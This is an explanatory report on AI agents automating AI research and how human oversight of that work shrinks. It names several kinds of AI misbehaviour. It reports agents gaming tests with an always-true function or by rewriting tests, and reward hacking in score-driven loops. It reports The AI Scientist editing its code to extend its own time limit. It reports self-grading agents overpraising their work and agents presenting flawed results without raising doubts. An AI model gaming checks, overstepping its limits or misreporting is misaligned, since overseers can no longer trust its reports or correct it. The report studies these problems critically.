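# Automated AI Research Pipelines and the Loss of Human Oversight

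## What is an automated AI research pipeline, and what counts as overseeing it?

In an automated AI research pipeline, AI systems do much of the work of improving AI systems. A research pipeline is the chain of steps from a research idea to a change in a model. Until recently, people carried out every step, but AI companies now hand many of them to agents, which are AI models that use tools such as a code editor or a computing cluster to pursue a goal over many steps. In a multi-agent pipeline, several agents divide the work, and some direct or check others.

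Two companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, describe this change in their own work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that in the company's engineering work, people set the goal and can leave the method to its model, Claude. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers delegate longer and more complex tasks to agents than they did at the start of the year, while people still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Neither company says that it has reached full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same.

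### From an idea to a better model

A developer makes a language model by training it on an enormous body of text (pre-training) and then on narrower material and feedback that shape its behaviour (post-training). An improvement can come from changing the text, the training code, the feedback or how the hardware runs. According to OpenAI, researchers usually design an improvement, write evaluations to judge it, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and put the successful ideas into a core training run. A failure at one step can hold up all the others.

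Epoch AI's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026) breaks this work down much further, into more than sixty tasks in six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Each phase has inputs and outputs. The "run" phase, for instance, might take a benchmark with its supporting software and produce a set of results, and its tasks range from monitoring a training run for problems to keeping a large computing cluster working. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, modelled the list on O*NET, a database of tasks in about 1,000 American occupations. It wrote its own list because O*NET's entry for computer research scientists was too vague to show what AI had taken over. It considered sorting the tasks by pre-training and post-training, but rejected the idea because jobs such as writing experiment code occur in both and real training does not divide so neatly. Epoch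 AI calls the list a first attempt and warns that future AI systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like present human work.

To illustrate the phases, suppose a team suspects that its training text contains too many pages of boilerplate, such as menus, cookie notices and product listings, and wants a filter that discards them before training.

| Phase | What happens to the filter | What a person traditionally checks |
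|---|---|---|
| Decide | The team picks this project over others and sets aside computing time. | A research lead asks whether boilerplate is really the problem and whether the likely gain justifies the cost. |
| Design | A researcher writes a rule (discard any page on which 30% of the lines repeat) and plans to train two small models, one with the filter and one without. | A colleague asks whether the comparison is fair and what else the rule would discard. |
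| Build | An engineer writes the code and produces the filtered text. | A second engineer reads the code, and somebody reads a few hundred of the discarded pages. |
| Run | The team trains and tests both small models. | The engineer on duty looks for crashes and odd readings, and confirms that the two runs differ only in the filter. |
| Analyse | The researcher compares the scores. | Colleagues ask whether the gain exceeds chance, and whether it holds on a test that nobody used to tune the rule. |
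| Communicate | The researcher writes up the result and proposes the filter for the next large model. | The lead reads the report against the evidence, then approves or refuses. |

Each entry in the last column is a validation step, where somebody checks work before later work relies on it. Reading discarded pages is dull, but it would show the team that the rule also throws out song lyrics and tables of figures, whose lines repeat for good reason. The team might never learn this from a general test score.

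### Planners, workers and reviewers

When agents take over such a chain, developers usually give them separate jobs. A planning agent turns a short request into a specification, which states what the finished system should do and what limits it must respect, and splits the work into tasks. Worker agents carry out the tasks, and reviewing agents test or judge the results. Fortune (2026) reported that Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, organised hundreds of agents into planners, workers and judges for a project that might have taken a human team months. According to The Decoder, planners in a later version write no code and workers do no planning. A single agent on a long job has to keep track of both the overall goal and the current detail, which helps explain why it drifts.

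An engineer at Anthropic built a smaller system, with one agent in each role, that wrote whole applications from a request of one to four sentences. The planner expanded the request into a full specification but left the technical detail open, because an early technical mistake would spread to everything built on it. Before each block of work, the worker and the reviewer agreed on what would count as finished. The reviewer then clicked through the running application as a user would and graded it against fixed thresholds. If the work missed any threshold, it was sent back.

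The engineer separated the two roles because agents that graded their own output praised it, even when it was plainly mediocre. Separation helped but did not solve the problem. In early runs, the reviewer found real defects but dismissed them as minor and passed the work anyway. Its grades looked reasonable only after its instructions had been rewritten several times.

An automated reviewer is an AI model that judges the work of another AI model, whether or not a person reads its verdict. Developers already use language models as judges "at massive scale", including to filter training data, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

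The invented filter would pass through a multi-agent pipeline roughly as follows. A person writes one sentence requesting a boilerplate filter that improves the model. A planning agent proposes twenty candidate rules, and a reviewing agent rejects the weak ones (decide and design). Worker agents code the rest while a reviewer checks the code for bugs (build). Another worker launches the small training runs, and a monitoring agent restarts any that crash (run). An analysing agent compares the scores, and a reviewer checks the statistics (analyse). A last agent writes a one-page report that recommends rule fourteen (communicate). Every phase still has a check, but the person only writes the initial request and reads the final report. An agent reads the pages the filter discards only if the specification requires it.

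Research systems already run much of this chain. *AutoData* (Meng, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent a pool of about 553 million documents and had it search for the best way to pick 2.6% of them. In each round, the agent writes a selection rule as a program, builds the subset, has a small 125-million-parameter model trained on a sample of it, reads the model's score on held-out text, and revises the rule. Four training runs with different random seeds make it less likely that a rule scores well by chance. One winning rule scores easily predicted text higher when its wording is also varied, which keeps repetitive boilerplate from scoring well.

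The gains over random selection from the same pool, which human-designed methods had already cleaned, were small. At each model size up to 897 million parameters, one of the two winning rules had the lowest prediction error. At 1.3 billion, random selection was slightly ahead (0.7055 bits per byte against 0.7064), a difference within the spread of repeat runs, though both rules still scored higher on average across downstream tasks. Someone who saw only the small model's score would have expected larger gains.

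Other systems use agents at other stages. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) adds an analyser that turns experimental results into lessons for the next round, and *AutoSFT* (2026) has separate subagents study a single round from four angles: the training data, the failures, the training signals and the earlier rounds. Agents seem to find choosing a research direction harder than pursuing one. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026), coding agents matched strong published methods within ten rounds, but they mostly adjusted variants of one approach, even when they had strategy guides and references to papers.

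All these loops are guided by a score, which exposes them to reward hacking, meaning that they can score well on a measure without doing what its designers meant it to capture. For example, a filter that happened to keep pages containing the test's questions would raise the score without improving the model. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) describes a partial defence. Its agents propose changes, edit code and submit experiments with no human intervention inside the search, but a separate evaluator controls the measurements. *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (2026) addresses a milder version of the problem, in which one of many candidates scores best on a test by luck. It selects among candidates on one set of data and keeps another for the final evaluation.

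The person who reads the final page of the pipeline's report is at risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A tidy report with several automated approvals attached makes this bias more likely.

### Where the person stands

Three terms describe a person's role in a pipeline. With a human in the loop, work cannot proceed past a given point until a person approves it, so the boilerplate filter waits for the research lead's signature. With a human on the loop, work proceeds by default while a person watches and may step in. The filter is then applied to the training data at midnight unless the lead objects, even if the lead is asleep. With a human out of the loop, work proceeds with nobody watching, and the lead learns about the filter from a monthly summary, if at all.

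Usage varies, particularly for "on the loop". Morris (2026), in *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops*, argues that people who inspect every line of code become a bottleneck because agents write faster than people can read. He would put them "on the loop", meaning that someone unhappy with an agent's output should fix the specifications, quality checks and guidance that produced it rather than the output itself. This may well be a good way to run a software team, but it assigns nobody to watch a run in progress. For questions of control, the older sense of the term, watching with the power to interrupt, is more useful.

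A single project can combine these positions. In the AutoData study, people chose the document pool, the size of the subset and the score to optimise, but no step of the search loop required their approval. Epoch AI's 0-to-5 scale of automation has a related boundary between levels 4 and 5. At level 4, the AI system completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. At level 5, it works from end to end with little or no human involvement. However, "approves" can mean anything from spending a day reviewing the evidence to clicking a button.

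### Oversight as understanding plus control

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight of AI research as the extent to which an actor understands the research process and exercises informed control over it to produce the desired outputs. A lead who approves a filter without knowing what it discards exercises control that isn't informed, while a researcher who knows what it discards but has no power to stop it has only understanding.

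They use three further terms to describe how oversight can fall short. Oversight demand is how much oversight the research process needs. Oversight capacity is the ability to supply it, including expertise, staff time and monitoring tools. The oversight gap is the difference between the demand and the oversight that people actually achieve. An organisation may achieve less oversight than its capacity allows because it leaves some capacity unused to save money or time, or because it is negligent.

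Suppose agents produce forty filters in a week and eight of them need a careful human reading. The team has the people and knowledge to read six, but under deadline it reads two. That leaves a gap of six filters, four of which the team could have read without hiring anybody. In practice, demand for oversight is much harder to count because people disagree about how much delay to accept for more safety. Chan and colleagues avoid that dispute by asking only what would raise or lower demand.

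Automation could narrow the gap in several ways:

- Researchers who no longer write routine code or run experiments have more time for oversight.
- Agents leave logs, written reasoning and other intermediate records, which make their work easier to audit than the equivalent human work.
- Automated research could speed up the development of oversight tools that work better or more cheaply than people do.
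- A company can monitor agents continuously, which would be impractical and socially unacceptable with human staff.
- More capable systems might make fewer errors than people, and so need less checking.

The list of ways in which it could widen the gap is longer:

- Results may be harder for people to understand, for example because they rest on new mathematics, and errors harder to notice.
- Companies may employ fewer researchers, which leaves less labour for oversight.
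- Researchers who stop doing hands-on work may lose the detailed knowledge of systems and code that they need to spot mistakes, or may give agents instructions and then not supervise them.
- Faster progress leaves less time to understand the work, and time pressure breeds carelessness.
- Decisions about dangerous capabilities may fall to a handful of people with few checks on them, which weakens oversight by society at large.
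- AI systems may make more errors than people, through limited ability, reward hacking or interference such as poisoned training data.
- Agents work faster than people and produce more experiments, code and decisions to review.
- If each round of research brings a larger jump in capability, each decision carries higher stakes.

Some of these possible effects would offset each other. Researchers could spend the hours they save on oversight, but Chan and colleagues note that they could equally spend them on advancing capabilities, which would increase the need for oversight. Toner and colleagues conclude that human oversight would probably decline, even though researchers could in principle oversee AI contributions closely, because automated research would produce less that people can readily read and competition would leave them less time to read it. This conclusion is expert judgement from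 a meeting in July 2025, before most of the systems described above existed. Chan and colleagues leave open whether the net effect would be positive or negative, and propose fourteen metrics for tracking it.

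## Which steps have people already handed over?

Anthropic and OpenAI have published measurements of the share of their research that agents now do. The companies report that agents write most of the code at Anthropic and can usually monitor a training run without help at OpenAI. People still choose most of the projects, supply most of the important ideas and decide which results to trust. Nearly all the figures measure how much work agents do, so they are much less useful for judging how closely anyone checks that work.

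### Most of the code

People have most clearly handed over the build phase. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released its coding agent Claude Code as a research preview. Anthropic's leaders have publicly put the share at 90% or more, but their estimate includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure probably understates Claude's share, because the company's attribution system has gaps and the lines it does not credit to Claude include files that other software generated automatically.

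A typical Anthropic engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures quantity rather than quality. Some of the extra work would not have happened without agents. In April, for instance, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, a job that the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. Anthropic reports that human review of all this code has become a bottleneck.

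Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported in 2026 that AI generates half of the new code at Google. That figure covers all of the company's software, so it is a poor guide to what agents do in model development at Google DeepMind.

### How often agents finish alone

A share of merged code leaves out the failed attempts and corrections that came before the merge. OpenAI has tried to measure how often agents succeed at the tasks researchers give them, grouping the tasks by how long a person would need to do them.

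On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over the previous six months, people had still stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

OpenAI's second report, which Infobae dates to 18 November, focuses on tasks that agents completed on their own. OpenAI estimates that between March and October the success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Despite these large gains, agents still either failed or needed help on almost two thirds of the longer tasks in October. These figures are compatible with the claim about the research intern, because a system can be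 capable of a task lasting days when someone directs it and still be unreliable alone on a task lasting one afternoon.

The averages cover kinds of work with widely different rates, a pattern OpenAI calls a "jagged frontier". The table lists rates that OpenAI published and others that *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* took from the same report.

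| Task at OpenAI | Completed by agents alone |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Creating environments in which models train or take tests | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

For whole phases, TechRadar gives 69% for communication and 58% for analysis between August and October. Agents therefore did better at reporting on research than at building what the research runs on. These figures are not directly comparable with Anthropic's 80% because the two companies count different things. If an engineer corrects Claude five times before merging a file, Anthropic still credits Claude with the lines, whereas OpenAI would not count that as a task an agent had completed alone.

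The difference between monitoring a run and launching one also matters for oversight. In the boilerplate example, one validation step was for the engineer on duty to look for crashes and odd readings. At OpenAI, agents seem to be better at this kind of monitoring than at most kinds of construction, so a team that delegates whatever agents do best may hand over some of its checks before the work being checked.

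Agents have also replaced some of the conversations between researchers. OpenAI teams that held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in a main internal channel for technical support declined too, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions did not move to another channel staffed by people. Asking agents instead saves time, but the people who ran office hours presumably now hear less about problems in other teams' experiments.

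OpenAI's researchers run far more agents than they did in the spring. In mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday. By October, it used 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, eleven times the level in May, according to Infobae. The August and October figures have different denominators, so the increase between them is approximate. By mid-October, more than two thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once, and over a tenth had at least sixteen.

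### Experiments with a fixed goal

Agents do especially well when somebody else has fixed the goal and the way to measure it. With each new model, Anthropic repeats a test in which Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and must make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average, and in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Anthropic cautions that the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the original code left, and that nobody should expect the same gain in real training. The comparisons between models, and with a person on the same task, are more informative.

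Anthropic gave agents more freedom in a longer experiment on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, a standard problem in AI safety. The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared findings with one another. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of this gap in roughly a week, while the agents closed 97% after 800 cumulative hours of work and about $18,000 of computing.

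The agents had taken over designing, building and running the experiments, along with much of the analysis, but people still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. This suggests why the rubric matters, since a near-perfect score on it did not show whether the method would help with the models people cared about.

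People also give Claude problems with no clear specification. Anthropic reports that Claude Code succeeded on 76% of the most open-ended tasks its staff gave it in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the cluster, and within about two hours it traced the fault to a single debugging setting and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that this would normally have taken two or three days. The engineer supplied neither a method nor a diagnosis, although everybody could see that something was broken and what a repair would look like.

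### Ideas and priorities

People have handed over far less of the decide phase to agents. When OpenAI sorted its coding agents' output by type of work, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction, even though every category had grown since January. Anthropic says people still have an advantage in choosing problems, judging which results to trust and recognising dead ends, which it groups under "research taste".

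Anthropic tested a small part of this ability. It found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a detour, showed several Claude models only the work up to that point, and asked each to propose a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's step 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

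Anthropic had selected these moments because the researcher could have done better. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A model with this record might be useful as a second opinion for researchers who suspect they are stuck, but it would be a poor replacement for them, because nobody knows in advance whether the researcher's own choice will be a strong one.

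OpenAI asked researchers where the main ideas behind two of its models had come from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, the pre-training researchers credited people with every idea they considered central and said models had helped implement them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, the pre-training researchers described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Infobae reports that researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

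The change between the two models is real but small, and the evidence for it is a few people's memories of conversations in which credit is hard to divide. One researcher in the same report had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long. Others complained that agents lacked research taste and produced "AI slop" that needed close review before anyone scaled it up.

### What "leads" means

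In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much AI research and development (R&D) AI itself performs, how well people oversee agents and how companies divide their computing power. To express the first as a single number, the company built a prototype R&D Automation Index on Epoch AI's 0-to-5 scale (AL0 to AL5). At AL3, Claude "collaborates", which means it can do large portions of a task under close human direction, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. At AL4, it "leads", doing most of a task under supervision. To reach AL5, it would also have to find the problem and deploy the solution by itself.

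By this measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or above, and none of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5. The 90% includes the 26% that Claude led, so Claude did at least 64% of the work under close human direction.

When Claude "leads" work on this scale, a person still makes the request and supervises. Bloomberg's Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, described the same share as work "driven by" Claude, which could suggest, more broadly, that Claude sets the course. A research lead who asks for a boilerplate filter and receives a finished one has delegated at AL4, even though they picked the project.

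An outside review supports the narrower reading. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR concluded in November that human researchers remained in control and used AI mostly as a research assistant, but that there were "some signs" that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part.

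Boris Cherny, the engineer who created Claude Code, has separately described AI adoption in five steps. Rentier Digital's *What Is Your AI Maturity Level?* turns his framework into a short self-test. It also argues that discussion of the framework overlooks how AI can build almost any software, but can also build the opposite of what its user needed. This objection also applies to Anthropic's index, because a higher level means that people delegated more, but not necessarily that they got what they wanted.

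### What the figures cannot show

Anthropic and OpenAI chose what to measure, collected the data and decided what to publish, and they used their own models for some of the judgements. A Claude model decides whether a Claude Code session succeeded, and OpenAI used an AI agent to classify the outcomes in its September report. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges both the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. The index depends on internal records such as Slack messages, so it covers only work that left a written record.

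The rules for counting successes introduce further problems. OpenAI's September success rates left out every task whose outcome was uncertain. This is reasonable for measuring success, but those tasks are also the ones that most need oversight. Anthropic counts a session as a success if Claude clearly did what the user asked without requiring corrections, so a session still counts if both the user and the judging model miss an error. Anthropic also reports that its staff have been correcting, redirecting and taking over from Claude less and less for a year, and treats this as evidence that the code works. Working code probably explains much of the decline, but the same decline would appear if staff had stopped looking closely.

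OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. In a hypothetical example, agents always succeed on 70% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. In March, researchers delegate 40 easy tasks and 60 hard ones, and the agents complete 40 of the 100. By October, researchers have learnt what agents are good at, so they delegate 80 easy tasks and 20 hard ones, and the agents complete 60. The success rate has risen by half, although the agents are no better at either kind of task. If growing trust instead leads people to delegate harder work, the change can hide a real improvement. OpenAI sorts tasks by length, but this removes only part of the effect, because two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty.

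Staff estimates of their own productivity are weaker evidence still. In a poll of 130 Anthropic research employees in March 2026, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report's staff survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of the small sample, the coarse questions, the way Anthropic framed them, and the known difficulty of getting calibrated answers.

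Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests that either Anthropic's employees overestimated their fourfold productivity gain or the company underestimated its effect. Anthropic had estimated that doubling its overall rate of progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it observed. The Redwood author guesses that making researchers' labour about five times faster would be enough. If that is right, a true fourfold gain should already have brought Anthropic close to doubling its pace.

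By October, employees were reporting a gain of around twelve times in informal Slack polls. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, partly because staff put little effort into them and partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, but called this estimate very uncertain. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI use.

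METR's review is the best outside check on any of these figures, but readers cannot verify it because Anthropic, which had the right to redact confidential information, removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

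### Who checked the work?

Published figures for the share of work done by agents do not measure how closely people review that work. An engineer may read every line an agent wrote, or may approve a colleague's code with little scrutiny. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote 80% of its merged code and describes the engineer's role as directing and reviewing. An automated reviewer also reads each proposed change before it can merge. One employee had not written any code for about five months, but that does not show how much of Claude's code the employee had read.

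OpenAI's rates for tasks that agents completed alone have a similar limit. They count tasks on which nobody had to help, but somebody may still have checked the results afterwards. OpenAI's researchers evidently check some of them, because TechRadar reports that apparently finished assignments can contain mistakes that take substantial human correction. Nobody outside the company can tell what proportion of finished assignments they check.

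The same researchers value their agents highly. In a survey of 101 members of OpenAI's research staff, the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's headcount for three months to keep frontier coding agents. In a separate question, the median was 30% of the team's computing power. These choices were hypothetical, but a team that really gave up staff would lose some of the people who could check the agents' work.

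Anthropic has published more direct figures on how it checks its agents' actions. In August, about 30,000 agents were running at once on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before it ran and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 20,000 over the month. A second system reads the records afterwards and, according to Mint, flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of those, or one in 2,000, reach a person.

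This monitoring is designed to catch immediate threats and harmful behaviour that develops gradually across several agents, not to check whether the research is sound. If an agent wrote a filter that discarded song lyrics along with the boilerplate, it would break no rule, and the monitor would probably not block it. Catching the mistake would depend on the project's ordinary reviews, which Anthropic's monitoring figures do not cover.

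## What changes when people only specify the features they want?

Some teams have already dropped the ordinary reviews that might catch a faulty filter. Team members describe what they want, and agents do the rest. Two examples became public in early 2026: a security company's team that ships code nobody has read, and an AI researcher's unattended experiments on a small language model.

### From autocomplete to the dark factory

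Dan Shapiro had watched dozens of companies struggle to use AI to write code. In *The Five Levels*, he sorted their progress into six levels, numbered zero to five, on a scale borrowed from driving automation. The table follows the summary by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *The Five Levels*.

| Level | Shapiro's name | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Spicy autocomplete | Writes the code, with suggested or pasted snippets |
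| 1 | Coding intern | Hands over unimportant pieces and reviews them in full |
| 2 | Junior developer | Programs alongside the model and reviews every line |
| 3 | Developer | Reviews code full time while AI generates most of it |
| 4 | Engineering team | Works on specifications and plans, as a manager would |
| 5 | Dark software factory | Supplies specifications and never looks at the code |

The name for level 5 comes from factories that robots can run with the lights off. Shapiro calls this level "a black box that turns specs into software", and he knew of a handful of teams working this way, each with fewer than five people.

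At least one frontier developer is moving in the same direction. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a July post by Boris Cherny, who numbers the steps of AI adoption differently. Cherny placed Anthropic on his step 3 and "pushing toward 4". At step 3, development runs automatically and people handle exceptions. At step 4, hundreds or thousands of agents run, Claude starts most of them, and people "steer by intent". Neither step includes a check that anybody understands the result.

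### StrongDM's Software Factory

StrongDM sells software that controls who can use a company's systems. Its AI team, three engineers who began work in July 2025, adopted two rules: no person may write the code, and no person may review it. McCarthy, the company's co-founder and chief technology officer, explains the reasoning in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (2026). In late 2024, he had noticed that agents on long coding jobs were starting to build up correct work instead of errors. He also suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on AI models has room to improve.

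In the team's first attempts, the agents did not get far without tests, and they took shortcuts when they had them. One shortcut was a function that always returns "true". If the function is supposed to check whether an employee may open a file, it will pass any test that tries only permitted employees, but it will let everybody in. Agents could also rewrite the tests, because the tests were in the same codebase as the code.

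The engineers therefore turned to "scenarios", which each follow a user through a whole job. For example, a new employee might join the finance department, ask for access to a spreadsheet, and lose that access after moving to another department. The team often keeps scenarios outside the codebase, where the coding agents cannot see them. Agents write the code and run it through the scenarios, and a language model judges the runs. The resulting score, "satisfaction", is the fraction of runs that would probably satisfy the user. Agents keep revising the code without human review.

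Running thousands of tests against real services would be slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous. Agents run by StrongDM's AI team built working imitations of Okta, Jira, Slack and three Google products, largely from the services' public documentation, as Willison explains in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (2026). The team can now run thousands of scenarios an hour and try out failures that it could not safely cause on a live system.

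Willison visited the team in October 2025 and found its demonstrations convincing. He compares the hidden scenarios to aggressive testing by an outside quality team, which is effective but expensive. He also thought security software was the least likely product for anyone to build from unreviewed code. McCarthy publishes no satisfaction scores, defect counts or comparison with reviewed code, so his account shows that a small team can work this way but provides little evidence of how secure the product is.

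A high satisfaction score could also hide a serious fault. Suppose 97% of 2,000 runs satisfy the user. The 60 failures might be minor annoyances, or they might all come from one scenario in which dismissed employees keep their access. The team's rules let people read the failed runs to find out. But a flaw that no scenario triggers won't cause a failed run, and under these rules nobody will come across it in the code.

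### Karpathy's autoresearch

Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, released a program in March 2026 that gives an agent a small but real language model to improve. Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, divides the work among three files:

- One file prepares the data and measures the results, and it stays fixed.
- One file contains the model and its training code, and the agent edits only this one.
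- One file contains instructions in plain English, and the person edits only this one.

The agent changes the training file, trains the model for exactly five minutes and reads a single score, the model's prediction error on held-out text. It keeps the change if the score improves, and otherwise discards it and tries something else. This allows about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 in a night, and in the morning the person finds a log and, with luck, a better model.

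*The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that improved training. When Karpathy applied all 20 to a somewhat larger model, it trained 11% faster. Tobias Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, ran the program overnight on his own model and reported a 19% gain from 37 experiments.

Some critics saw Karpathy's agent as little more than AutoML, a family of older methods that also search automatically for better models. Karpathy replied that those methods were far weaker, because his agent writes arbitrary code, learns from earlier experiments and can use the internet. This freedom also makes the search harder to oversee. Engineers using the older methods usually list the possible settings in advance, so they know the options even if the result surprises them, but nobody can list everything an agent might write.

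Karpathy's design compensates by keeping the code small. He limited the agent to one file partly so that people could review its changes, and the training program has only 630 lines. A frontier developer's training code is orders of magnitude larger, but Karpathy expects every frontier lab to adopt the method, with swarms of agents tuning small models and promoting the best ideas to larger ones, while humans "(optionally) contribute on the edges".

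Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio (2026), in *pAI/MSc*, attribute successes of this kind to a narrow task, a quick test and an automatic score. Academic research tends to lack all three. It has no fixed set of options, a result's importance may become clear only after years, and no single number measures whether work is new, correct and valuable. Their system is meant to turn a researcher's hypothesis into a draft paper with at most ten human interventions. People remain responsible for novelty, correctness, citations and the decision to publish.

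### Research from a single sentence

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026) describes a system designed to automate much more. The AI Scientist generates ideas within a field that the user names, discards those too close to published work, writes and runs the experiments, drafts a paper and reviews it. For a blind trial at a machine-learning workshop, it was given only the workshop's broad theme. Human reviewers gave one of its three papers an average score of 6.33, probably enough for acceptance at a workshop that took 70% of submissions, but the other two fell short.

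Bodkin and colleagues describe this work as an agenda to automate AI research fully, without human inspections. That fairly describes where it is heading, but people did inspect the work in the workshop trial. Lu and colleagues picked the most promising outputs by hand at each stage, and checked whether the code correctly implemented the idea when they chose the final three papers. They point out that without this filtering the system would have written the same papers, along with others, at a higher total cost. But someone would still have had to find the good ones, and incorrect implementations were among the system's common failures.

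Co-author Jeff Clune hopes for scientific communities of AI agents in which each discovery builds on earlier ones, according to UBC's *Researchers create an "AI Scientist" that conducts its own scientific research* (2026). In such a community, later papers could rely on an undetected error in an earlier one.

*Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a system that can also write the specification. In its autonomous mode, a person supplies only a goal in plain language. One agent then searches the literature for an open problem and writes the full task, including the program that verifies solutions. The system runs this verifier on at least four cases with known answers, and an adversarial audit replaces the human approval that the verifier would otherwise need. By default, the system looks for problems whose answers a program can check exactly, and these are much easier to handle without a person.

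### What people learn along the way

People who build something keep finding out what they should have asked for. In the boilerplate example, an engineer who finds the song lyrics goes back to the research lead, who realises that repetition was a poor description of the problem. The mistake is in the specification, so checking the filter against the specification will never reveal it.

Agents also fail to raise doubts that a person would probably have raised. *Applying an Agentic Coding Tool for Improving Published Algorithm Implementations* (2026) reports on eleven experiments implemented by Claude Code. Claude Code misidentified dataset files in some cases and used synthetic data in another, and it produced plausible results with no sign that they needed checking. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026) warns that an agent may follow an unproductive direction for too long, especially if the research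 plan lacks detail. It recommends keeping human correction even at the highest level of autonomy, where the researcher periodically reads the agent's report and revises the plan while the agent continues working.

Even a sound specification leaves most choices open. The request for a boilerplate filter does not settle whether a row in a table counts as a line, whether two lines match if only the date differs, or whether the rule applies to languages nobody on the team reads. Twenty independent either-or choices would allow more than a million different filters that all satisfy the request. Human engineers make many such choices without much thought, but they ask about the ones that look important, and colleagues can ask them about the rest.

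Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, describe specifying only the desired features as delegating discretion as well as action. In their example, when experiments ran past a time limit, an earlier version of The AI Scientist tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. The researchers wanted quicker experiments, and a human assistant would probably have understood that without being told.

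The wording of a request can influence the results more than its writer intends. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a coding agent that chose its own questions and wrote five papers about them. During development, the kind of research it produced varied with the one or two sentences that set the research area.

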